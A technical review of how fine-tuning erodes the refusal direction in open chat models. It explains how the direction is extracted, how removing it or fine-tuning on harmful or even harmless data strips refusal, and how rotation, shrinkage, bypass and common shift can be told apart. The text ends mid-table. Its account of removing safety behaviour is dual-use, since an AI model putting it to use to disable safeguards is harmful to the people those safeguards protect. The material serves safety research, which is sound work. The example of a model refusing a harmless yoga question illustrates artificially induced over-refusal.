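# What happens to a language model's refusal direction when fine-tuning erodes its safety behaviour

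## The refusal direction and the loss of refusal under fine-tuning

A refusal direction is a direction in a chat language model's internal activations that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones. In 2024, researchers showed that in many open models, refusal depends largely on one such direction. Pushing the activations along it makes the model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it makes the model stop refusing most harmful ones. Other researchers had already shown that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can remove much of a model's refusal behaviour, sometimes even when the training data contain nothing harmful.

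Fairly recent work examines how these two findings connect. It compares a safety-trained chat model before the fine-tuning under study (the original model) with the same model afterwards (the fine-tuned model).

### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically several thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The open model Llama-3 8B has 32 of them, and its 70-billion-parameter sibling has 80. A layer does not overwrite the vector that reaches it. It computes something and adds the result, and it does this twice: attention, which combines information from the current token and earlier ones, adds its output, and then the MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time, adds its own. The running sum at each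 token position is the residual stream. With x(l) for the sum as it enters layer l,

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer the model converts the sum at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Each activation is therefore identified by its layer and token position, so a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations in Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers. The residual stream is a sum, so what one layer adds stays in it unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

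Chat models wrap the user's message in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the message to mark where the model's answer begins. Because these tokens are the same for every prompt, any difference in their activations between two prompts must come from what the model has computed about the requests. These positions are therefore a good place to look for a decision to refuse.

### Difference in means, and three tests

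Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, start from 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They run the model on all of them and record the residual stream at every layer and at every template token after the instruction. At each address they average the harmful activations into a mean μ and the harmless activations into a mean ν, and the candidate direction is the difference:

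r = μ − ν.

The length of r is the distance between the two means. Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector. The dot product of any activation with that unit vector is the activation's projection, a single number that measures how strongly the direction is present in the activation.

A difference in means is easy to compute but proves little on its own, because harmful prompts also differ from harmless ones in vocabulary, topic and tone, and the difference captures all of that along with anything related to refusal. The method also produces a candidate direction for every combination of layer and closing template token, which makes 160 for Llama-3 8B, with its 32 layers and five such tokens. Arditi and colleagues therefore choose among the candidates by intervening in the model and observing how it behaves on 32 further harmful prompts and 32 further harmless ones.

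To save time, they estimate the probability of refusal without generating full answers. A given model tends to open its refusals with the same few tokens ("I cannot", "I'm sorry"), so they use the probability it assigns to those tokens at the start of its answer as the estimate. The score is the log-odds of that probability, which is zero when refusing and not refusing are equally likely.

The chosen direction is the candidate whose removal from the activations gives the lowest refusal score on harmful prompts, provided it passes two other tests. Adding it to the activations on harmless prompts must raise the score above zero, meaning the model becomes more likely than not to refuse them. Removing it on harmless prompts must barely change the model's next-token probabilities, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) below 0.1. This last test excludes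 directions whose removal breaks the model.

Another rule excludes directions from the last fifth of the layers. A direction that close to the output may represent little more than the word "I" or "As", and removing it would stop the model from producing that word without changing what led it to refuse.

The layer and token position of the selected direction vary considerably between models. In Llama-3 8B, the direction comes from layer 12 of 32, at the first template token after the instruction. In Llama-2 70B it comes from layer 21 of 80, and in Qwen 72B from layer 62 of 80, both at the last token. The effect of adding the direction on harmless prompts also varies in strength. Llama-3 8B reached a refusal score of 7.7, while Llama-3 70B reached 0.13 and barely passed selection.

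### What the direction does in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues found a working refusal direction in all 13 open chat models they tried, which came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers. Adding it to the activations on 100 harmless instructions raised refusal rates. With the direction added, Gemma 7B responded to a request for three physical benefits of yoga by saying that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous.

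In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to newer Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and to prompts in 14 languages. A direction computed from English prompts alone also reduced refusal in the other languages, so it is unlikely to be a by-product of particular English words.

Activation addition adds a multiple of the refusal direction to the residual stream while the model runs, and applying it at one layer is enough to induce refusal. Removing the direction, however, requires intervening at every layer, as Wang and colleagues state. The difference may arise because the stream is a running sum. A vector added at layer 12 stays in the sum for all later layers, whereas a component removed at layer 12 can return if a later layer adds it again.

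Refusal may not depend entirely on a single direction. HarmBench is a public set of harmful prompts with a classifier that decides whether an answer complies. After the refusal direction was removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of these prompts when it ran without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but with only 22.6% when it ran with the system prompt. Something in the model still supported refusal, and later work has looked for refusal in more than one dimension.

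Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and do not settle what the direction represents. It might represent refusal itself, or it might represent "harm" or "danger", which then leads the model to refuse. The difference matters for fine-tuning because a fine-tuned model could still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

### Fine-tuning weakens refusal

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a new task, such as answering medical or legal questions, by training it further on example prompts and answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it, so that the model computes with W + BA. B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one, so their product can change the layer's output only within a few dimensions, the number of which is called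 the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million.

The early reference point for the loss of refusal is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of models' answers to 330 harmful prompts from 1 to 5, and the paper reports the share graded 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, raised it much less, from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat.

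Newer models have been no more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six open models on 100 harmful examples each. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% to 96% of the harmful test prompts before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The other five models, fine-tuned with LoRA, refused 6% or less afterwards.

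With harmless data, the outcome depends far more on how the model is trained. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised it from 6.2% to 75.4%. LoRA training lowered it to 2.4% with 100 examples but raised it to 44.8% with 5,000. The learning rate and batch size also differed between the two techniques, so these results don't isolate the effect of the technique itself.

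The run that produced the 75.4% figure also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 68.6 to 55.0, so part of the lost refusal may come from more general damage. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is arguably more informative, because the model still scored 65.3 on the exam but gave unsafe answers to almost half of the harmful prompts.

Narrower training data can have the same effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. But harmless fine-tuning does not always make a model more compliant. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), full fine-tuning on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 88% to 75.5%, while fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on WikiQA,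 a question-answering dataset, raised its refusal rate from 97% to 100%.

That Qwen model also began to refuse more harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes safe prompts that sound alarming, the share of safe prompts the model refused rose from 2.8% to 15.6%. Gemma's answer about yoga is an artificial example of over-refusal. Anyone trying to restore lost refusal has to report over-refusal too, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts.

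### Refusal rates and unsafe-answer rates

Most studies of fine-tuning report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts on which the model's safety behaviour fails, but they define failure differently. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) defines ASR as one minus the refusal rate, so every answer without a refusal counts as a successful attack. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, similarly count answers that show no refusal pattern on their general test set. Guo and colleagues instead use another language model to judge whether the answer is unsafe. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) uses the strictest definition of the four, counting only answers that are both harmful and not refusals.

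These definitions can classify the same answer differently, because an answer can lack a refusal and still be harmless. Arditi and colleagues describe a modified Llama-3 70B that, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, did not refuse but correctly explained that no such evidence exists. An answer can also contain a refusal and still be harmful. A modified Qwen 72B opened with a standard refusal phrase and then outlined the harmful plan. A search for refusal phrases counted this answer as a refusal, while a safety classifier marked it unsafe.

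Lee and colleagues measured how often this occurs. Their check for refusal phrases disagreed with Llama Guard, a classifier Meta trained to detect unsafe content, on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts (10.6%). In 92% of these disagreements, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. The looser kind of ASR is therefore likely to overstate the harm.

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, for example, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on Winogrande reduced its refusal rate on HarmBench's harmful prompts from 96% to 81%, so ASR under the loose definition rose from 4% to 19%. Its average harmfulness on StrongREJECT, a different set of forbidden prompts, stayed at 0.016. These results don't strictly contradict each other because the prompt sets differ, but a reader who saw only one of them would be misled about the effect of the fine-tuning.

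For the refusal direction, the refusal rate matters more than the unsafe-answer rate, because Arditi and colleagues used refusal behaviour to select the direction. The unsafe-answer rate also depends on whether the fine-tuned model is still competent enough to give a harmful answer.

When refusal falls from 95% to almost nothing, neither rate shows what has changed inside the model. The direction that Arditi and colleagues' method finds may now point somewhere else. Harmful prompts may project less strongly onto the old direction. Or the projection may be as strong as before, but later layers no longer turn it into a refusal. Finding the direction again also takes some care because, as Chhabra and colleagues point out, fine-tuning can shift the layer and token position at which the selection tests locate it.

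## Rotation, shrinkage and bypass defined, and how to tell them apart

Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing through rotation (the refusal direction changes), shrinkage (harmful prompts project less strongly onto the original direction) or bypass (later layers no longer act on the projection). A fourth possibility is common shift, in which harmful and harmless prompts move by the same amount along the direction. The gap between them stays the same, but the harmful prompts can fall below the level at which the model refuses.

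Rotation, shrinkage and bypass can happen together, and most current measures respond to more than one. In *RefusalGuard*, for example, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples both weakened the projection and rotated the refusal directions.

### The formulas

At a single layer and token position, let μ and ν again be the original model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, r = μ − ν their difference, and u = r/|r| the original refusal direction. Let μ′, ν′, r′ and u′ be the same quantities for the fine-tuned model, computed on the same prompts.

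Rotation shows up in the cosine similarity of the two unit vectors, which is their dot product:

cos θ = u · u′

The cosine similarity between the refusal directions before and after fine-tuning is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), which tracks the direction during training, treats an absolute value near 1 as minor drift. This ignores the sign, so a complete reversal would count as no drift, even though harmful prompts would now lie on the side where harmless ones used to be.

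Shrinkage concerns how far harmful prompts reach along the original direction. Their mean projection is u · μ in the original model and u · μ′ in the fine-tuned one. A related quantity is the gap between harmful and harmless prompts on the original direction:

gap = u · μ′ − u · ν′ = u · r′

In the original model the gap equals |r|. In the fine-tuned model it equals |r′| cos θ, because r′ is |r′| times u′. Dividing the new gap by the old one gives

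new gap / old gap = (|r′| / |r|) × cos θ

The gap can fall because the difference in means became shorter, because it rotated, or both. A fall to 14% of the original gap could come from the length halving and the difference in means rotating to a cosine of 0.28 with the original direction. In shrinkage alone, the length falls while the cosine stays near 1.

*RefusalGuard* calls measurements on the original direction "anchored" and those that estimate the direction again in the fine-tuned model "comparative". One of its anchored measures, which for a single direction is the size of an activation's projection divided by the activation's whole length, can fail to separate rotation from shrinkage because activations contain much besides refusal. Suppose an activation has 10 units along u and 20 along unrelated directions, giving a ratio of 0.45. The ratio falls to 0.15 if the 10 units shrink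 to 3, and to 0.13 if they keep their length but rotate until only 2.8 remain along u, so it barely distinguishes the two changes.

Chhabra and colleagues report the gap as d′, which is the gap divided by the pooled within-class standard deviation of the projections. d′ measures how cleanly the direction separates the two classes of prompts. It can also fall when the gap hasn't changed, if the projections within a class become more spread out. For example, a gap of 10 gives a d′ of 5 when the standard deviation is 2, and 2.5 when it is 4.

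Bypass cannot be read from the projection alone, because it concerns what later layers do with the projection. A simple model of their response is

refusal score = g × projection − t

where g is the gain, t is the threshold, and the model refuses when the score is above zero. Bypass means that the projection is as large as before but the score it produces is lower. The log-odds score that Arditi and colleagues use to select directions can serve as the refusal score, since it has the same zero point. To measure the response, a researcher adds different multiples of u to the activations and records the score each time, in the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. The comparison with the original matters because models differed widely in this response before any further fine-tuning, as the scores for the two Llama-3 models showed.

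Guo and colleagues use a different score, the refusal–compliance margin. It is the highest logit (the model's raw score for a token, before conversion to a probability) among a set of refusal tokens, minus the highest logit among a set of compliance tokens. The margin can fall because the refusal logit drops or the compliance logit rises. In the second case, the model may still compute a refusal signal of the usual strength, so it helps to report the two logits separately.

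Common shift means that both classes move by the same amount c along u:

u · μ′ − u · μ = u · ν′ − u · ν = c

If nothing else changes, then r′ = (μ + cu) − (ν + cu) = μ − ν = r. The shift cancels, so the direction, its length and the gap are all unchanged. A study that compares only differences in means would therefore find no change in a model that has stopped refusing. Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a trained probe. After fine-tuning, it still tended to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, even where its fixed threshold no longer told them apart.

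### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the original direction u were (1, 0), so the projection onto u is the first coordinate. In the original model, harmful prompts have activations at (10, 0) and harmless ones at (0, 0). The gain is 1 and the threshold is 5. The model refuses harmful prompts, because 10 exceeds 5, and answers harmless ones.

Under rotation, fine-tuning moves harmful prompts to (2.8, 9.6). They are still 10 units from the harmless prompts, but the new direction is (0.28, 0.96), so its cosine with the old one is 0.28. Later layers still respond to the first coordinate, which is now 2.8, and the model no longer refuses.

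Under shrinkage, harmful prompts move to (3, 0). The direction stays the same, with a cosine of 1, but a projection of 3 is too small to trigger refusal.

Under bypass, harmful prompts stay at (10, 0) and the gain falls from 1 to 0.2. The projection of 10 now contributes only 2.

Under common shift, every prompt moves by −7 along u. Harmful prompts end up at (3, 0) and harmless ones at (−7, 0). The difference between them is still (10, 0), but the harmful prompts are below the threshold.

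The rotation case assumes that the later layers still respond to the original direction. If they had turned with the activations and now responded to the direction (0.28, 0.96), harmful prompts would still score 10 and the model would still refuse. A low cosine is therefore evidence of lost refusal only if the later layers have not turned too. This may be one reason why *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which compared fine-tuned models with the chat models they came from, found only a weak association between the cosine and the loss of safety.

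### Adding the original direction back

An obvious test is whether activation addition with u restores refusal in the fine-tuned model. In the example, adding 4 along u raises the projection of harmful prompts to 6.8 under rotation, 7 under shrinkage and 7 under common shift. All three exceed 5, so the model refuses again. Under bypass the projection rises to 14, but the gain reduces it to 2.8 and the model still complies.

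Under rotation and shrinkage, adding a larger dose of 7 makes the model refuse harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because it moves the harmless prompts from 0 to 7. Under common shift, the same dose returns harmless prompts from −7 to their original value of 0, and the model behaves exactly as the original did. Under bypass, 7 is still too little. The model refuses harmful prompts only when the dose is above 15, since 0.2 × (10 + 15) = 5, and it refuses harmless prompts too when the dose is above 25.

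The same arithmetic works in general. With a dose d, the model refuses harmful prompts when g × (harmful projection + d) exceeds t, and harmless prompts when g × (harmless projection + d) exceeds t. The doses that restore refusal without causing over-refusal therefore run

from t/g − harmful projection to t/g − harmless projection.

The width of this range is the gap on the original direction. The range is 2.2 to 5 for rotation and 2 to 5 for shrinkage, and the two would be identical if the rotation had moved harmful prompts to (3, 9.54). Re-adding the original direction therefore cannot distinguish rotation from shrinkage, because in both cases the harmful prompts have too small a projection on u. The cosine between u and u′, or a trial of the new direction, can distinguish them. In the example, adding 4 along u′ restores refusal under shrinkage, where u′ equals u. Under rotation, it raises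 the projection on u by only 1.12, to 3.92, which is not enough.

The dose at which a model starts to refuse harmless prompts is a better indicator of changes in the later layers. It was 5 in the original model and stays at 5 after rotation or shrinkage, because neither changes the later layers or the harmless prompts. It rises to 25 under bypass and to 12 under common shift.

But a higher dose doesn't identify what has changed. Raising the threshold from 5 to 25 would produce the same range of useful doses as cutting the gain to 0.2, and raising it to 12 would produce the same range as the common shift. The projections of harmless prompts distinguish the common shift from a higher threshold, since they move only in the common shift. Measuring the refusal score at several doses distinguishes a lower gain from a higher threshold, because a lower gain makes the score rise more slowly with dose,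 while a higher threshold doesn't change the slope. Refusal rates don't show the slope well because they record only whether the score passed zero.

Arditi and colleagues' standard dose is the full length of r, or 10 in the example. That dose would cause over-refusal after rotation or shrinkage and still do nothing under bypass. Much larger doses may push activations so far from their usual range that the model produces nonsense. If refusal has not returned by then, the cause may be bypass, or the model may have started producing nonsense before the dose was large enough to restore refusal.

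### What each outcome predicts

Activation patching doesn't require choosing a dose. It replaces one model's activation at a layer with the other model's activation on the same prompt. Putting the original model's activation into the fine-tuned model tests whether the fine-tuned model's later layers can still produce a refusal. The reverse patch tests whether the fine-tuned model's activation still contains what the original model's later layers need to produce one.

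The table gives the results for the four cases in the example. All additions and patches take place at the layer where the projection was measured.

| Test | Rotation | Shrinkage | Bypass | Common shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of u and u′ | 0.28 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the difference in means (10 before) | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful projection on u (10 before) | 2.8 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Harmless projection on u (0 before) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −7 |
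| Gap on u (10 before) | 2.8 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Add 4 along u | refuses harmful only | refuses harmful only | refuses neither | refuses harmful only |
| Add 7 along u | refuses both | refuses both | refuses neither | refuses harmful only |
| Doses along u with refusal of harmful prompts only | 2.2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 15 to 25 | 2 to 12 |
| Add 4 along u′ | refuses neither | refuses harmful only | refuses neither | refuses harmful only |
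| Original activation in the fine-tuned model | refusal returns | refusal returns | refusal stays lost | refusal returns |
| Fine-tuned activation in the original model | refusal disappears | refusal disappears | refusal remains | refusal disappears |

The harmful projection is nearly the same under rotation, shrinkage and common shift, so a study that reports only this number shows that harmful prompts no longer reach as far along u, but not why. Adding the cosine and the harmless projection takes little extra work, because both can be computed from activations the study has already recorded. An unsigned projection, such as the magnitude in *RefusalGuard*, is also misleading under common shift, because the harmless prompts at −7 would appear to activate the direction more strongly than the harmful ones at 3.

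The result of patching depends on the layer. A patch above the layers that cause a bypass also replaces their output, so refusal returns. The prediction that refusal stays lost holds only for a patch below those layers, which is why experimenters patch at many depths.

Real models will also be less tidy than the example because each class contains many prompts with different projections. A mean harmful projection of 5 could come from all harmful prompts moving to 5, or from half staying at 10 while the other half fall to 0. In the second case, the model would still refuse half of them. Plotting each prompt's projection against whether the model refuses it would show which has happened.

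### How low is a low cosine?

The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Llama-3 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.28 between the refusal directions before and after fine-tuning would be unremarkable in two dimensions, but here it is about 18 standard deviations above the average for random vectors. The two directions are still clearly related, even though only about 8% (0.28²) of the new one's squared length lies along the old one.

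The figure of 0.016 is calculated as if all directions were equally likely. But activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, and two differences in means can overlap along the high-variance directions for reasons unrelated to refusal. A more realistic baseline comes from shuffling the harmful and harmless labels in each model, recomputing the differences in means and taking their cosine, then repeating this many times with independent shuffles.

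A cosine of 1 is also the wrong comparison, because each direction is estimated from a limited number of prompts, so two estimates from the same unchanged model will differ. To measure how much, one can split the prompts into random halves, compute a direction from each half and take the cosine of the two. This split-half cosine is the highest value one could expect between two models when their directions are computed from separate sets of prompts of that size.

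It is possible to work out roughly how large the effect is. Let v be the average squared distance of a prompt's activation from the mean of its class, and n the number of prompts per class in each half. The squared error in each mean is then about v/n, and in the difference between two means about 2v/n. The split-half cosine is approximately

|r|² / (|r|² + 2v/n)

Arditi and colleagues use 128 prompts per class, so n would be 64 after splitting each class in half. To illustrate the problem with invented values, suppose |r| is 10 and prompts typically lie 20 units from their class mean, so v is 400. The error term is then 12.5, and the split-half cosine is 100/112.5, or 0.89.

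If the fine-tuned model undergoes pure shrinkage, with |r′| equal to 3, the error term stays the same but the signal is much smaller, so the split-half cosine drops to 9/21.5, or 0.42. Comparing a direction from one half of the prompts in the original model with a direction from the other half in the fine-tuned model would give about 0.61, the square root of 0.89 × 0.42, even though the true cosine is 1. Shrinkage can therefore look like rotation just because a shorter difference is harder to estimate.

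Dividing the measured cosine by that square root approximately corrects for the error. Running both models on the same prompts also reduces the problem, because the two estimates then share much of their sampling error. But shared error can make the two directions look more alike than they are, so the split-half figures for both models are still useful.

In a related check, Chhabra and colleagues computed a difference in means on a random half of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, then tested how well it separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other half. This guards against a direction that fits only the prompts it came from, but it doesn't give a ceiling for the cosine, which would require computing a direction from each half.

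### When the layer or token position moves

Chhabra and colleagues ran the selection procedure again on five models fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The selected layer or token position changed in all five. In the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, the direction was selected from layer 14 at the last token. It moved to layer 13 at the fifth-from-last token after medical fine-tuning, to layer 12 at the fifth-from-last token after finance fine-tuning, and to layer 12 at the second-from-last token after law fine-tuning. In Gemma-2-9B, it moved from layer 31 to layer 21 at the same token after medical fine-tuning, and stayed at layer 31 but moved to the fifth-from-last token after finance fine-tuning.

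The cosine between the original direction at layer 14 and the new one at layer 13, taken from different tokens, reflects both the effect of fine-tuning and the ordinary difference between two places in the network. As a control, the cosine between the original model's own directions at those same layers and token positions shows how much of the difference existed before fine-tuning.

*Safety Direction Adapter* avoids the mismatch by measuring every model at the same layer, near the middle. But if the refusal signal has moved to another token or layer, this method will show shrinkage even though the signal is intact there. It seems best to report the cosine at both the original position and the newly selected one.

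Some of these moves may mean very little, because neighbouring layers can be almost tied in the selection tests. Repeating the selection on the original model with different prompts would show how often the selected layer changes from 14 to 13 without fine-tuning. A move from layer 31 to layer 21 is harder to explain by a near tie, though the same check would apply.

### When the model no longer refuses

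The hardest problem is telling whether r′ still represents refusal. Even after fine-tuning has removed refusal, a difference in means will give some direction, because harmful and harmless prompts still differ in topic and wording, and the model may still recognise the harm.

Lee and colleagues found in their controls that harmful and harmless prompts can be separated without safety training. They measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used only the words in each prompt separated AdvBench's harmful requests from Alpaca's instructions with an AUROC of 0.992. Chhabra and colleagues measure separation on the same two datasets, and much of Arditi and colleagues' data comes from them too. On a better-matched set, with harmful and harmless prompts from a single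 source, models that had never had safety training still reached 0.907 to 0.944.

Suppose the original difference consists of 8 units of refusal and 6 units of topic at right angles to it, for a total length of 10. Fine-tuning removes the refusal part and leaves the topic part alone. The new difference has a length of 6, its cosine with the old one is 0.6, and the gap on the original direction is 3.6. This would look like a mixture of rotation and shrinkage that left some of the refusal signal in place, even though none remains.

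The result would be even more misleading if the original difference had only 3 units of refusal and 9.54 of topic. After the refusal part disappeared, the cosine would be 0.95 and the gap would be 9.1 out of 10. Together with the loss of refusal, these numbers would look like bypass, because the signal seems intact and the later layers seem to ignore it. So the cosine can be near 1 even when refusal is completely lost, and *Safety Direction Adapter* found models with such cosines whose safety had degraded considerably.

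Arditi and colleagues chose their direction by testing whether it changes refusal. Those tests show that the direction contains something that affects refusal, but they don't rule out that it mostly represents topic.

The tests also work poorly on a model that has stopped refusing. Arditi and colleagues drop harmful prompts from their validation and test sets if the model is more likely to answer than to refuse. In a model that refuses almost nothing, that rule would discard nearly every prompt. Without the rule, the main selection criterion would still measure little, because removing a direction cannot reduce refusal that is already absent. The refusal score may also become unreliable. For Llama-3 models it relies on a single opening token, "I", and fine-tuning could teach a model to begin helpful answers with "I" or refusals with another word.

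Addition still works as a test. If adding u′ to the fine-tuned model's activations on harmless prompts makes it refuse them, u′ still has some connection to refusal. If it doesn't, u′ may represent only topic or recognised harm, or the later layers may no longer respond to it. Patching can help to distinguish these explanations. Another check uses safe prompts that sound alarming, such as those in XSTest. If the original model answers them but their activations project strongly on u, then u responds to alarming wording as well as to refusal. A projection that remains after fine-tuning is then weak evidence that the refusal signal remains.

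## Rotation: cosine similarity before and after fine-tuning

Published cosine similarities between the refusal directions before and after fine-tuning range from 0.18 to 1.00. Most of the evidence comes from two papers. One follows three models through training, and the other compares 20 public models with chat models from the same families. Their results support rather different answers to whether rotation explains the loss of refusal.

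### Drift over ten epochs

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* covers the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The researchers fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 everyday dialogues from Alpaca, using LoRA with rank 8 on the attention matrices. At several checkpoints, they recomputed the difference in means at the final prompt token in every layer and measured its cosine similarity with the original direction.

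The models lost much of their safety even though the fine-tuning data were harmless. Attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.1% to 61.2% in Llama 2, from 5.7% to 71.3% in Llama 3 and from 18.9% to 69.1% in Qwen2. The paper counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and averages the rate over two sets of direct harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusal).

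The refusal direction drifted in all three models. The paper plots the cosine similarities but doesn't give their values, so the pattern of drift is more useful than its size. The largest change came in the first epoch. The direction kept drifting after that, but the last five epochs added little. Drift tended to increase with depth in both Llama models, while in Qwen2 it was stronger in the middle layers. In every model, the direction drifted strongly in the layers near the output.

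The researchers suggest that the refusal direction moves most at the start of training because the loss is highest then, which makes the updates large. They note that fine-tuning also tends to do most of its damage to safety early. This shared timing is consistent with the direction having a causal role in that damage, but it is weak evidence because large early updates would change almost everything else in the model too.

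Drift in the late layers is also hard to interpret, because a direction there may mostly reflect the next word. The original model starts its response to a harmful prompt with the first word of a refusal, and its response to a harmless prompt with something else. Once the fine-tuned model answers both, much of that contrast disappears, so the difference in means has to change. The late layers would therefore drift even if the model stopped refusing because of a change much earlier in the network.

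The models also lost far more safety on jailbreaks than on direct requests. On a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5, graded by GPT-4o, Llama 2's average on direct requests from AdvBench rose from 1.03 to 2.02. When the prompt also told the model to begin with an enthusiastic yes, the average rose from 1.05 to 4.49. If the researchers computed the direction from direct requests, as Arditi and colleagues did, the cosines apply to the kind of prompt on which refusal held up best.

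### A penalty on changes in projection

To test whether the drift causes the loss of safety, the same researchers added a penalty to the training loss and called the method ProCon. Before training, they recorded the projection z₀ of each answer token in the training data on the original refusal direction, at every layer. During training, z is the current projection of the same token, and the model minimises

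ordinary training loss + α × sum of |z − z₀| over layers and answer tokens.

They either kept α at 0.1 or 0.2 throughout, or set it to 1 or 2 for some warm-up epochs and then trained without the penalty. In another version, they added 1,000 safety examples to the data. The table shows the ASR for each version.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
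| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty during warm-up | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty during warm-up, plus safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning in all these runs. The cosine similarities also moved closer to 1, especially in the deeper layers.

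This is fairly good evidence that the original direction is still involved in refusal after fine-tuning. The penalty constrains only one number per activation at each layer, yet even the light version lowered ASR by more than 30 points in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

It doesn't show that rotation was the cause, because the penalty depends on projections and not on the angle. In the two-dimensional example, harmful prompts start at (10, 0) and harmless ones at (0, 0). Suppose the penalty covered both sets and fine-tuning moved only the harmful prompts. If they moved to (10, 10), the direction would turn by 45° and the cosine would fall to 0.71, but the penalty would be zero because their projection on the original direction would still be 10. If they moved to (3, 0), the separation would shrink without any rotation, so the cosine would still be 1 but the penalty would be 7 times α.

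The experiment's training data were harmless, so the penalty directly constrained only harmless projections. It also affected harmful prompts, but indirectly, because they pass through the same weights. Of the changes that could explain lost refusal, the penalty most directly opposes common shift, which moves harmless prompts along the direction and leaves the cosine at 1. The penalty may have lowered ASR by preventing common shift or shrinkage, with the smaller rotation as a side effect.

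The penalty might also work by limiting how far training can move the model. The paper's ablations vary the penalty's strength, the layers it covers and the length of the warm-up, but not the direction it penalises. Penalising projections onto a random direction would be a useful control. SWAT, a rival method that shifts more of the learning to parts of the network that can change with little harm to safety, reduced Llama 3's ASR to 31.4% without constraining the refusal direction. Neither version of the penalty achieved an ASR that low without safety examples. Measuring the cosine similarity between the SWAT models' refusal directions before and after fine-tuning would show whether a model can stay safe while its refusal direction rotates.

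In one ablation, applying the light penalty only at the last layer gave an ASR of 48.3% in Llama 2, 69.7% in Llama 3 and 46.1% in Qwen2. This achieved 40%, 19% and 70%, respectively, of the improvement from penalising all layers. If drift at the output were the main problem, penalising the last layer alone should have helped more in the Llama models.

### Twenty public checkpoints

*Safety Direction Adapter* compares models that other people had published on Hugging Face with a reference chat model from the same family. The researchers computed both directions at the last token after the instruction, at a fixed layer near the middle: layer 8 for Llama 1B, 14 for Qwen 1.7B, 16 for Llama 8B and 28 for Qwen 27B.

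The table shows all 20 checkpoints. Weight distance is the relative change in one MLP matrix at the measured layer. Safety lost is the fall in a 100-point score averaged over five benchmarks of harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A negative number means the checkpoint was safer than the chat model.

| Reference model | Checkpoint | Cosine | Weight distance | Safety lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
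| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Aegis-SFT-DPO | 0.18 | 18.3% | 14.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B (before instruction tuning) | 0.40 | 18.3% | 17.5 |
| | code-instruct | 0.41 | 18.3% | 3.1 |
| | CyberXP Agent | 0.86 | 3.8% | 2.0 |
| | Instruct-v2-FC | 0.88 | 1.3% | 5.7 |
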